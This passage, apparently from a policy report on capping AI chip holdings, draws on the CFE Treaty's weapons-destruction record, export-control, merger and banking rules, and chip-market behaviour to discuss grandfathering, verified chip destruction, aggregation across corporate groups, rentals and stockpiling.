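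But a full exemption would most benefit the companies with the most chips. A newcomer could hold only one million H100-equivalents, while the company with a full exemption would still have twice as many after three years. If both used the same share of their chips for research and had the same research labour, Tadepalli's formula suggests that the older company would make software progress about 38% faster. A full exemption would also protect an American lead over China of roughly nine to one, which China would have little reason to accept.

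Grandfathering also shortens the warning time if an owner breaks the agreement, and more time is lost under a stricter cap. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, an owner that kept 1.5 million could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 19 days instead of 29, a loss of ten days. Under a cap of 100,000, an owner that kept 150,000 would need 195 days instead of 292, a loss of more than three months.

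Letting owners keep existing chips above the cap under monitoring, but not replace them, seems the best compromise. It protects money already spent without giving early buyers a permanent right to a larger fleet. The exemption should end when an owner sells the chips, because otherwise a rival could exceed the cap by buying them.

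## Destroying the excess: the record of the CFE Treaty

An owner with more chips than a cap allows has to get rid of the excess, and other governments will want proof that the chips are gone. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) dealt with this problem for weapons. Its members eliminated about 50,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other items in 40 months, mostly by cutting them up, and inspectors checked the serial numbers.

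Twenty-two members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances on five classes of weapon in the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, a chapter of an official US history, gives the holdings the two sides declared.

| | Ceiling per alliance | NATO held | Warsaw Pact held | NATO to remove | Warsaw Pact to remove |
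|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 5,949 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 | 4,631 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 | 2,334 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 | 0 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 | 0 | 0 |

NATO's cuts are larger than the table's ceilings require because its members chose lower limits for themselves. Even so, the Warsaw Pact had to remove nearly three times as many weapons as NATO. An equal cap on chips would similarly require the United States to remove more than China.

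### What counted as destroyed

The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required owners eliminating weapons to leave them in a state that would "preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes," unless the protocol made an exception.

The protocol allowed an owner to destroy a tank by cutting it, blowing it up, crushing it or smashing it, and described the acceptable results in detail. Cutting meant severing the gun tube within 100 millimetres of the breech, ruining the breech, and removing pieces of the turret mounting and of both sides of the hull. Crushing had to make the hull and turret at least 20% narrower. Smashing meant dropping a steel wrecking ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places.

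The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the negotiators required owners to destroy the parts that gave a tank its firepower, mobility and protection. For artillery, owners had to destroy both the tube and the breech, because an army could otherwise fit a spare tube to the old breech. Owners could keep other parts, such as aircraft wings. They had to present the parts to be destroyed as one assembled item, so that nobody could collect pieces from wrecks and pass them off as a working tank.

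Countries could also convert some vehicles to civilian uses, such as bulldozers, cranes or fire engines, after cutting off the gun and part of the armour. Each country could convert up to 5.7% of its permitted number of tanks, to a maximum of 750, though every country could convert at least 150. Countries could also put up to 1% of a class of equipment or eight items, whichever was more, in museums and other displays.

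### Notice, inspections and deadlines

The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* required a country to give at least 15 days' notice before it began a round of destruction, naming the site, the weapons and the method. Other members could send inspectors to any round, and the host could not refuse them. The inspectors could record factory serial numbers or put their own marks on the weapons, and the site kept a register of each item. The pieces had to stay available for three days after the round ended.

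Inspectors had the right to watch all of the destruction, but they seldom did. The Federation of American Scientists describes a typical team that arrived at the start, recorded the serial numbers, perhaps watched one or two items being cut, and went home. A team came back at the end to match the numbers on the pieces with those recorded. This saved a lot of money, but it worked only if the numbers survived the destruction.

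The members began applying the treaty provisionally on 17 July 1992. Each country then had to complete 25% of its cuts in every class of weapon within 16 months, 60% within 28 months and all of them within 40 months, by 17 November 1995. Countries could leave some retired weapons waiting for disposal, but normally no more than 1% of their holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. Without this limit, they could have kept a reserve of weapons that were officially waiting to be scrapped.

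### Results and costs

*The CFE Treaty* (Federation of American Scientists) reports that members had eliminated 50,170 items by the deadline, including about 19,200 tanks and 18,600 armoured vehicles. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) counts 47,424 items, or 95% of the required total. The two counts may cover slightly different categories. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Belarus, Ukraine and Russia missed their national quotas, but both alliances were under their ceilings. Members had carried out more than 2,500 inspections of all kinds by the deadline, and disputes arose in fewer than 50.

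The total kept rising after the deadline. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reports estimates from 50,000 to more than 70,000 items, depending on the period covered.

Destroying weapons was expensive. Germany, which had inherited East Germany's arsenal, spent an estimated 100 million marks or more, even though it sold or gave many of its surplus weapons to NATO allies. Belarus estimated that destroying 3,758 items would cost $33 million, or about $8,800 each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cost of TLE Reductions*.

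In December 1992 Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and Germany asked the treaty's committee in Vienna for cheaper ways to destroy equipment, and it approved several the next year. Russia showed that disabling one side of a tank's drive system worked as well as disabling both. Germany crushed light vehicles in a large compactor, and Poland won approval to smash artillery with an eight-ton ball. Belarus still stopped work in February 1995, and President Lukashenka called the cost "economically unjust". Belarus resumed in the autumn, after Germany and the United States offered help, but missed the deadline.

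The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States, Germany and the Netherlands avoided destroying 2,450 tanks by transferring them to other NATO members. The recipients took on the duty to eliminate an equivalent number of weapons. The United States gave away 1,994 tanks and destroyed 639 M-47s, a model from the early 1950s.

### Equipment moved beyond the Urals

Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 items east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, which broke no rule. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* notes that Moscow would otherwise have had to destroy most of them. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, a critical paper from 1990, reports that Soviet diplomats gave the cost of destruction as one reason for the move.

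The Soviet Union also reassigned weapons inside the area to naval infantry, coastal defence and the Strategic Rocket Forces, and argued that the treaty did not cover those forces. NATO members replied that a tank in the area counted no matter which force held it, and many countries suspended ratification.

Moscow settled both disputes with pledges in June 1991. It accepted legally binding limits of 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 972 armoured vehicles on its naval and coastal units, and agreed to eliminate the same numbers on top of its existing obligations. The rocket forces kept 1,701 armoured personnel carriers without any matching cut. Moscow also made a political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved there. Inspectors had no right to visit, so Moscow promised to leave evidence that satellites could see.

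Russia met only about a third of the second pledge on time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* reports that a Russian general blamed the expense and said that weather and neglect had already made the equipment useless. In May 1996 the other members accepted a new deadline of 2000. They also agreed that, under certain conditions, Russia could leave vehicles outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open until they decayed. Foreign experts could examine the vehicles before Russia scrapped them. Russia finished with the tanks in June 2003, seven and a half years after the original deadline.

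Members of the CFE Treaty completed 95% of the cuts on time where inspectors could visit, while Russia completed about a third of its cuts on time east of the Urals, where inspectors could not. Inspections probably explain only part of the difference, because Russia's pledge to make the eastern cuts also had less legal force and Russia was short of money.

Owners could evade a chip cap in similar ways if it covered only some territory or some kinds of owner. A company with data centres abroad could ship its excess to a non-member country, or a government could reassign chips to its military. The cap should therefore count all of an owner's chips, wherever they are and whichever unit uses them. Its baseline date should fall before negotiations end, because owners could otherwise move chips or buy more during the talks.

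### Russia's withdrawal

The treaty's inspections did not last as long as the destruction. Graef writes that NATO members refused to ratify an updated version until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the treaty, and in December it stopped allowing inspections and sending detailed data. NATO members later stopped carrying out their obligations towards Russia but kept applying the treaty among the other parties.

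Russia's full withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023. NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary", and by the end of the year, 19 of the 29 remaining parties had formally given notice of suspension. Some said they could reverse the decision if Russia returned or the war in Ukraine ended.

When Russia left the treaty, it escaped the inspections but did not get back the tanks it had already cut up. To replace them, it had to build new ones or repair other old ones. This is the main advantage of destruction over storage or monitoring, which stop working once the inspectors leave.

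### What would count as a destroyed chip

An H100 is a package containing a processor die and several stacks of memory, mounted on a board that supplies power and connects it to the rest of the server. Breaking only the board would not be enough, because a skilled repair shop could move the package to another one. Destroying only the memory would leave an intact die that might be repackaged with new memory, much as an intact artillery breech could be fitted with a spare tube. The safest rule is to destroy both the die and the memory stacks.

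Destroying AI chips is easier than destroying data. Companies that dispose of solid-state drives shred them into small particles because an intact memory chip may still hold readable files. An AI chip's high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and a crack across the die normally ruins the processor. A rule that no fragment of the die may be wider than five millimetres would require much more damage than is normally needed to disable the chip.

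Shredding has a drawback, though, because it also destroys the serial number. Inspectors would have to watch every chip go into the machine. A press that drives a steel punch through the die and memory would leave most of the board intact, including its number. The inspectors could then work as they did under the CFE Treaty:

1. They compare the serial numbers with the register and put a tamper-evident seal across each package and its board.
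2. They choose a random sample, switch those chips on, read the electronic identifiers and run a short speed test.
3. The owner punches the chips and stores the remains.
4. The inspectors return, check the seals, numbers and holes, and issue a certificate.
5. A recycler shreds the remains and recovers the metal.

The sample matters because an owner could put a good chip's label on a dead one and keep the good one. As with declarations, a random sample of 300 would probably include a fake if 1% of the batch were fake. But in a batch of 500,000, that 1% would be 5,000 chips, so inspectors would probably want a larger sample. They would also need repair records for chips that no longer switch on.

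The CFE Treaty's list of parts to destroy seems a better model for handling salvage than the general ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A chip authority could require owners to destroy AI processor packages and the high-speed switches that connect them. Owners could keep power supplies, cooling equipment, ordinary processors and storage drives, which would be of little use to a hidden cluster that lacked AI chips.

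### How long it would take to destroy 500,000 chips

The company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents and a cap of one million has to remove 500,000. If they are all H100s in standard eight-chip servers, it has to empty 62,500 servers. The table is based on five sites working eight-hour days. The rates are guesses, since there is no public record of anyone destroying AI chips on this scale.

| Step | Assumed rate | Assumed capacity | Working days |
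|---|---|---|---|
| Remove chips from servers | 4 hours of labour per server | 200 technicians | 156 |
| Check seals and serial numbers | 2 minutes per chip over both visits | 20 inspectors | 104 |
| Punch the chips | 10 seconds per chip | 5 presses | 35 |

The steps can overlap, so the job would take about as long as its slowest step, which is 31 weeks, or seven months. With twice as many technicians, removal would take 78 days, the serial-number checks would become the slowest step, and the whole job would take about five months. If each server took eight hours of labour instead of four, the original workforce would need 14 months.

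Owners would probably give up their oldest chips first, as the United States did with its M-47s. The A100, the model before the H100, has about a third of the H100's computing speed, so the company would have to destroy almost 1.6 million A100s. The same workforce would need nearly two years to remove them. If the company destroyed B200s instead, it would have to remove only 220,000, which would take 69 days.

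Intermediate deadlines like the CFE Treaty's would show early whether an owner was stalling. Over an eight-month programme, the same proportions would require the company to destroy 125,000 chips within just over three months and 300,000 within about five and a half. The treaty's full 40 months would be far too long, because at recent growth rates the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 24-fold in that time.

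### Alternatives to destruction

Some excess chips could remain useful, or at least intact, if the authority accepted more risk. The table compares the options.

| Option | CFE counterpart | How quickly the owner could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Cutting or smashing | Only by getting new chips |
| Permanent disabling | Conversion to bulldozers | Possibly never, if the change is physical |
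| Sealed storage | Fenced storage sites | Weeks or months |
| Monitored use | None | Almost immediately |
| Transfer to another owner | Tanks given to NATO allies | As soon as the new owner gives them back |

Tanks in **sealed storage** still counted towards the CFE Treaty's ceiling. According to NTI, each alliance could have only 16,500 of its 20,000 permitted tanks in active units. The other 3,500 had to stay in designated storage sites, and countries normally had to give 42 days' notice before taking them out. A cap on chip holdings should likewise count stored chips, because 500,000 H100s, once reinstalled and running at 40% of their rated speed, could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days.

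Storage makes most sense for a limited period, such as while chips are waiting to be destroyed. It could also help at the start of an agreement, when governments may hesitate to destroy chips before they know whether the other side will comply. But the authority could not wait for stored chips to become harmless, as CFE members did with Russia's rusting tanks. Chips last a long time in a dry warehouse, and better algorithms would allow the same chips to train a more capable model each year.

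**Permanent disabling** could preserve more of a chip's civilian value. A manufacturer might be able to slow down chips it has already sold, much as Nvidia slowed the H20 before selling it, but proving that the change is permanent would be difficult. When CFE members converted attack helicopters to support roles, inspectors could have panels removed to check that the wiring was gone. A speed test can show that a chip is slow, but not whether new software could make it fast again. Until the manufacturer can show that the change is physical, the chip should count at its full score.

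**Monitored use** keeps services running, but it offers the least protection if the owner expels the inspectors. The authority could limit it to a small share of each owner's allowance, as the CFE Treaty did with converted vehicles. A company with a cap of one million H100-equivalents could keep an extra 57,000 at the treaty's rate for tanks (5.7%), or 150,000 at its rate for armoured vehicles (15%).

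**Transfer** avoids waste and would help a corporate cap spread computing power among more companies, but it doesn't change the world's total. NATO's rule could reduce the total as well, by requiring a company that received 100,000 H100-equivalents to destroy the same amount of its own older hardware.

### Where the comparison with tanks breaks down

CFE members were mostly getting rid of weapons they no longer wanted. In November 1995 NATO members held 57,194 items in the five classes, 27% below their combined ceiling of 78,800, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Residual Levels*. The Federation also attributes many of the cuts to economic and strategic changes after the Cold War. AI companies, by contrast, are buying chips as fast as they can and would probably stay as close to a cap as the rules allowed.

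AI chips also differ from surplus tanks in that they are worth far more than it would cost to destroy them. The tanks had little civilian value, so governments complained about the price of cutting them up. At an assumed $50 an hour, the labour to remove 500,000 H100s would cost about $12.5 million, while the chips would be worth about $15.6 billion at mid-2025 prices. The owner would also lose the income from them. Cheaper methods of destruction would therefore do almost nothing to reduce resistance.

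Governments could order their armies to destroy tanks, but a government that agreed to a chip cap would need legal power to take privately owned chips out of use and would have to decide whether to pay the owners. Belarus suspended its weapons cuts for more than six months because of a $33 million bill, so chip owners with billions at stake might well resist more strongly.

Finally, destroyed chips are quick to replace. The Soviet Union built about 3,400 tanks a year in the late 1980s, according to the Heritage Foundation, so replacing the 6,000 tanks it pledged to destroy would have taken almost two years. Broadcom alone recently shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google TPUs in a quarter, or 500,000 in a little over three weeks. The new chips would also use less power for the same work, so without a firm limit on replacements, a company could spend seven months destroying old chips and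 end up with a better fleet.

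## Ceilings for countries and company groups: evidence from existing law

Any cap has to apply to a particular holder, but the holder is often hard to identify. A company could move chips to an affiliate or rent them from a friendly firm, and many countries host chips that foreigners own. Export controls, merger law and bank regulation all have rules for deciding whose assets to count together.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

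The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, came close to setting national ceilings in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely barred from buying them. Each of the remaining countries got an allocation for 2025 to 2027. The default was 790 million TPP (the export-control score), or about 49,900 H100s, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A country could get up to twice that by making security commitments to the United States. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards.

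The allocation capped exports under ordinary licences, not a country's total holdings. Chips already in the country and chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei did not count towards the cap. Scrapping an old chip would not have made room for a new one, though it would under a cap on holdings.

A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). These exempt chips did not count towards the country's allocation, so thirty buyers importing the maximum could together have exceeded it in one year.

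Chips belonging to companies that BIS had approved in advance did not count either, according to BIS guidance on the rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. The first let companies based in the United States or a close ally place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country in the middle group. These companies had to keep at least 75% of their capacity in the United States and allied countries, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. The second let companies based elsewhere, outside the countries of concern, buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years.

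Google had 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have placed 350,000 in a single country, seven times the default allocation. The five American hyperscalers together could have placed about a million, twenty times the allocation.

These placement limits resembled a holdings cap more closely than the country allocations did, because BIS would have had to know a company's total stock of chips to calculate 7% of it. But they limited the percentage of its chips a company could place abroad rather than the number, so it could raise its ceiling abroad by buying more chips at home.

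Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American allies and partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries in the middle group. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The episode therefore gives no evidence about compliance, but it shows how much resistance even a loose ceiling can meet. A cap on what American companies hold at home would probably meet more resistance.

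### How a group could stay under a company cap

Suppose no company may have more than one million H100-equivalents. A parent company owns and uses 600,000, and four affiliated firms own others:

- A cloud subsidiary has 300,000 and rents them all to outside customers on long contracts. The parent owns 80% of it.
- A joint venture has 200,000. The parent owns 40% but appoints most of the directors, and it shares the chips equally with its partner.
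- A leasing vehicle has 400,000. Outside investors own it, and the parent has leased all the chips for five years.
- A friendly cloud company has 250,000 and has promised 150,000 of them to the parent for four years. The parent owns 15% of it.

The table shows how many of these chips would count against the parent under three rules, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| | Chips owned | Majority ownership | Control | Long-term use |
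|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Cloud subsidiary | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Joint venture | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Leasing vehicle | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Friendly cloud company | 250 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 1,750 | 900 | 1,100 | 1,250 |

If the law treated each firm separately, all five would comply. Under a majority-ownership test, the group is 100,000 chips below the cap. It is 100,000 above under a control test and 250,000 above under a long-term-use test. Counting every chip the parent either controls or uses would give a total of 1.65 million.

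The parent could also reduce its stake in the cloud subsidiary from 80% to 49%, which would remove another 300,000 chips from the majority-ownership total. It could keep control through shares with extra votes, and all the chips could keep running.

Companies also lease chips through separate vehicles for ordinary financial reasons. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI was arranging for such a vehicle to buy Nvidia chips with investors' money and rent them to xAI for five years. An authority therefore couldn't treat every leasing vehicle as an attempt to evade the cap.

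### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

Since November 2023, US law has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips are going elsewhere, such as to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A national cap could use the same test to assign a company's chips to a country. Tracing each subsidiary to the company at the top of its group would also work well for a corporate cap, but joint ventures with several parents would need a further rule.

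The test's main weakness is that a front company may have no formal link to its real customer. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the missing chips, shows how hard such links can be to trace. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is roughly 1.5 million H100s at a kilowatt each.

Even the straightforward cases caused confusion. After the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Framework, some Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the 2023 licence requirement still applied (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their chips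 until further notice, but it doesn't define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026). Under a holdings cap, an exemption this vague could let companies keep chips acquired by getting around the rules.

### The 50% affiliates rule

BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that need special licences to receive American technology. In September 2025 it extended those requirements to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Previously, a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

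On 10 November 2025, the government suspended the rule for a year as part of trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, so the rule was not in force in early December 2026.

In an example from the compliance company Kharon, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of company C, so C is subject to the rule. C owns 50% of company D, so D is subject to it too, even though the listed companies' combined economic interest in D is only 25%. The calculation starts again at each level, so a long chain of subsidiaries does not dilute the original owners' responsibility.

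The rule does not cover companies that a listed party controls without owning half of them. In the example group, the joint venture, the leasing vehicle and the friendly cloud company would not be covered. The rule also extends only from a listed company to its subsidiaries, so it does not restrict an unlisted parent or the parent's other businesses. A corporate cap would have to include both.

Adding up stakes creates a different problem for a cap, because regulators must assign a number of chips to each holder, whereas export controls only require them to establish whether a buyer needs a licence. If two unrelated companies each own 25% of a third, the affiliates rule establishes that the third is affected, but not how to divide its chips between its two owners. And if two companies each own half of a joint venture, a 50% test would count all its chips against both.

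Under the affiliates rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a buyer, but cannot find out how much, must get a licence before selling. A similar provision would be useful in a chip register. A cap could bar companies from receiving chips until they had shown who owned them, which would have been a serious obstacle for Megaspeed.

### Control in merger law

Competition authorities look beyond share ownership, because one company can often run another while owning less than half of the other's shares. EU merger law defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company through shares, contracts or other means. A minority shareholder that can veto the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers may therefore have joint control. Under the simpler American rules on merger filings, a company controls another if it holds at least half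 the votes or can appoint at least half the directors.

Either definition would cover the joint venture in the example. EU law also has a way to avoid double counting. To decide whether companies are big enough for a merger review, officials generally divide the turnover of a jointly controlled business equally among the companies that control it. If the partner in the example had joint control, the same method would count 100,000 of the venture's chips against each company, bringing the parent's total to exactly one million.

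But influence can be slow to assess, especially between AI companies and their suppliers of computing power. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. That took 15 months, long enough at recent growth rates for the world's stock of AI computing power to more than triple. An authority enforcing a cap would need a presumption of control, perhaps at the American threshold of half the votes or directors, that applied immediately and that a company could challenge later.

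Ordinary leases would usually fall outside merger law's definition of control, because a customer can use a supplier's machines without running the supplier.

### Consolidated supervision of banks

Bank regulators apply capital requirements to whole groups so that a bank cannot hide risky loans in a subsidiary. They strengthened international supervision after BCCI collapsed in 1991. BCCI had split its business between companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and no single supervisor oversaw the whole group.

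Under American bank law, an investor with 25% of any class of voting shares controls a bank, a much lower threshold than in the affiliates rule. The Federal Reserve may find control below 25% if the investor has other ties to the bank, such as seats on the board or large business contracts. Under this approach, a company that kept its stake in a chip owner at 49% would count as controlling it, and one that kept its stake at 15% sometimes would too.

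Before the 2008 financial crisis, several banks sponsored investment vehicles that they didn't own and that held mortgage securities off the banks' balance sheets. When the vehicles ran into trouble, the banks often rescued them. Citigroup took on about $49 billion of its vehicles' assets in December 2007. American accounting rules now generally require a company to consolidate such a vehicle if the company directs the vehicle's most important activities and bears a significant share of its gains or losses. The parent in the example might have to consolidate the leasing vehicle if it decided how the chips ran and promised to compensate the investors for a fall in the chips' resale value.

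The international limit on large exposures is even closer to a holdings cap. A bank may not normally lend more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. Borrowers can be connected because one controls the other or depends on it economically. One sign of dependence is that one company gets at least half its annual receipts from the other. By that standard, the leasing vehicle would count in full, and the friendly cloud company probably would too, because it rents 60% of its chips to the parent.

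The table applies all four approaches to the example group.

| Approach | Total, H100-equivalents | Affiliates it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate parent | 900,000, or 1.1 million with the joint venture | Leasing vehicle, friendly company |
| 50% ownership | 900,000 | Joint venture, leasing vehicle, friendly company |
| Control in merger law | 1.1 million, or 1 million with joint control | Leasing vehicle, friendly company |
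| Bank rules on control and dependence | 1.75 million | None |

The bank rules catch the most chips, but they also count 200,000 that the joint venture's partner and the friendly company's other customers use. The parent could still avoid the rules by renting 40% of the capacity of each of five cloud companies, since none would then depend on it for half its receipts. An authority would need to see the rental contracts to find such arrangements. This is fairly realistic for chips, because the few companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power could have permanent supervisors, as large banks do.

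### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

For years, US export law placed almost no limits on who could rent a chip. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully import H100s could therefore rent them in another country.

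BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, changed this. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. BIS decides on applications case by case.

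The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. If an operator in Thailand bought chips to serve local banks and later wanted to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, it would then need a licence, even if someone else had imported the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. A holdings cap would need a similar rule, because a long rental can transfer a large amount of computing power from one company to another while the chips stay in place.

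BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole, so operators cannot stay below the threshold simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together.

But the threshold applies to each data centre, not to a customer's total rentals worldwide. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of fifty unconnected operators would have 35,000, with every site below the limit. It could use them to serve an existing model in many cities. If it joined them for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but BIS would have to find out. A cap on use would avoid this by adding up each customer's rentals across all suppliers.

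The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. An inspector would have to check that the chips were used for such systems. Under a holdings cap, the chips would count in full whatever their use.

### Counting the owner, the user or both

A cap on ownership is easier to enforce than a cap on use, because sales records show who bought a chip and chips change owners less often than users. But it would hardly affect OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips. With a cap on use of one million H100-equivalents, OpenAI would have been 740,000 over the limit in December 2025.

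A cap on users alone has the opposite gap, because Microsoft could own any number of chips as long as it rented them to enough different customers. If the agreement collapsed, Microsoft could end the contracts and take the machines back, whereas OpenAI could use them only while Microsoft let it. Ownership and physical custody therefore matter more for limiting what someone could seize, and use matters more for limiting what a developer can train today.

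The best solution is probably to count a chip against both the company that owns it and the company that uses it, with a separate ceiling for each role. A cloud company might be allowed to own three million H100-equivalents but use only one million for its own models, while a developer without data centres could rent up to one million. Companies would then have less reason to restructure a purchase as a lease. The ceilings would still need an aggregation rule, or a developer could divide its rentals among subsidiaries.

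Counting only long-term rentals would leave a dangerous gap, because a developer that rented a million H100s could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP on a six-week contract. Counting every large rental while it lasts and exempting small ones would be safer. Governments have already begun to require some of the necessary records. A US rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case approval of H200 sales to China and requires exporters to provide lists of certain remote users, identified by their location or ultimate parent, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

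### Foreign-owned chips on a country's soil

National caps raise the same problem with more parties. Suppose an American company owns 400,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and rents 100,000 of them to a Chinese developer. If chips are counted by territory, all 400,000 count toward Malaysia's cap. If they are counted by the owner's headquarters, they all count toward the United States' cap. If they are counted by use, 100,000 count toward China's cap and the rest toward the caps of the other customers' countries.

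US law has used all three approaches. The Diffusion Framework counted ordinary licensed chips against the host country but left out those of approved companies. The remote access part of the November 2026 rule depends on the user's headquarters or ultimate parent. Another part requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. Two identical data centres in Malaysia can face different rules if only one has an American owner.

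The CFE Treaty counted American tanks in Germany against the United States, which is a precedent for counting chips by owner. But American soldiers guarded those tanks and could drive them home. A company's data centre has no such protection, and the host government could send in police to seize the chips. If the main purpose of a cap is to limit what a government could seize, chips should count against the country where they are.

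Counting by territory would still leave Chinese companies free to rent large amounts of computing power abroad. A limit on each user would restrict the largest of them, and the host country could cut off their access if China broke the agreement. The harder problem is that small countries would use up their own allowances by hosting foreign companies. Malaysia, for example, might refuse new data centres or charge heavily for the space. One remedy would be to let the owner's government transfer part of its national allowance to the host along with the chips, which would leave the combined ceiling unchanged.

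## Buying ahead of a limit: evidence from chip markets

If a cap lets owners keep whatever chips they hold on its first day, they have a reason to buy as many as they can before then. The prospect of a cap could therefore make the stock grow faster, leaving the authority with more excess chips to deal with when the cap takes effect.

### When early buying pays

Consider a company that expects to be at its ceiling once the cap begins. After that date, it can have an extra chip only if it bought the chip beforehand and the authority lets it keep it. Buying early pays if

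p × V > C

where p is the chance that the company may keep the chip, V is what the extra chip would earn under the cap, and C is the cost of buying the chip now and holding it until the cap begins.

An H100 cost about $31,000 in mid-2025. Suppose a year's financing adds $3,100 and storage adds $900, so C is $35,000. Suppose also that the cap makes computing power scarce, and the extra chip would earn $60,000 after running costs. The company should buy if it thinks its chance of keeping the chip is above 58%. The table compares a generous baseline date with one that has already passed when the company places its order.

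| Baseline date | Chance of keeping the chip | Expected earnings | Cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day the cap begins | 90% | $54,000 | $35,000 | $19,000 gain |
| A year before the order | 10% | $6,000 | $35,000 | $29,000 loss |

The chance is still 10% under the earlier date because negotiators might give in to lobbying. On an order of 100,000 chips, the company would expect to gain $1.9 billion under the later date and lose $2.9 billion under the earlier one.

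These figures assume that the chip sits unused until the cap begins and is worthless if the company can't keep it. If the company could resell it for $20,000, the expected loss under the earlier date would shrink to $11,000. If it also had power and customers for the chip, and earned $15,000 from it in the first year, it would expect to gain $4,000. The company might well have bought such a chip even if it expected no cap, so stockpiling is hard to distinguish from ordinary demand.

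### Nvidia's chips for China

US export controls have given Chinese companies several reasons to buy early. In the first half of July 2023, after reports that Washington might restrict the A800, a dealer said the chip's price had risen 20–30% in about a week, according to TMTPost's *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips*. In the example above, a 25% rise would lift the break-even chance from 58% to about 73%, so when a rush raises prices, buying early becomes somewhat less attractive.

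In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) values these chips at $1 billion. Together the chips amount to roughly 32,000 H100-equivalents. The same companies had ordered another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024.

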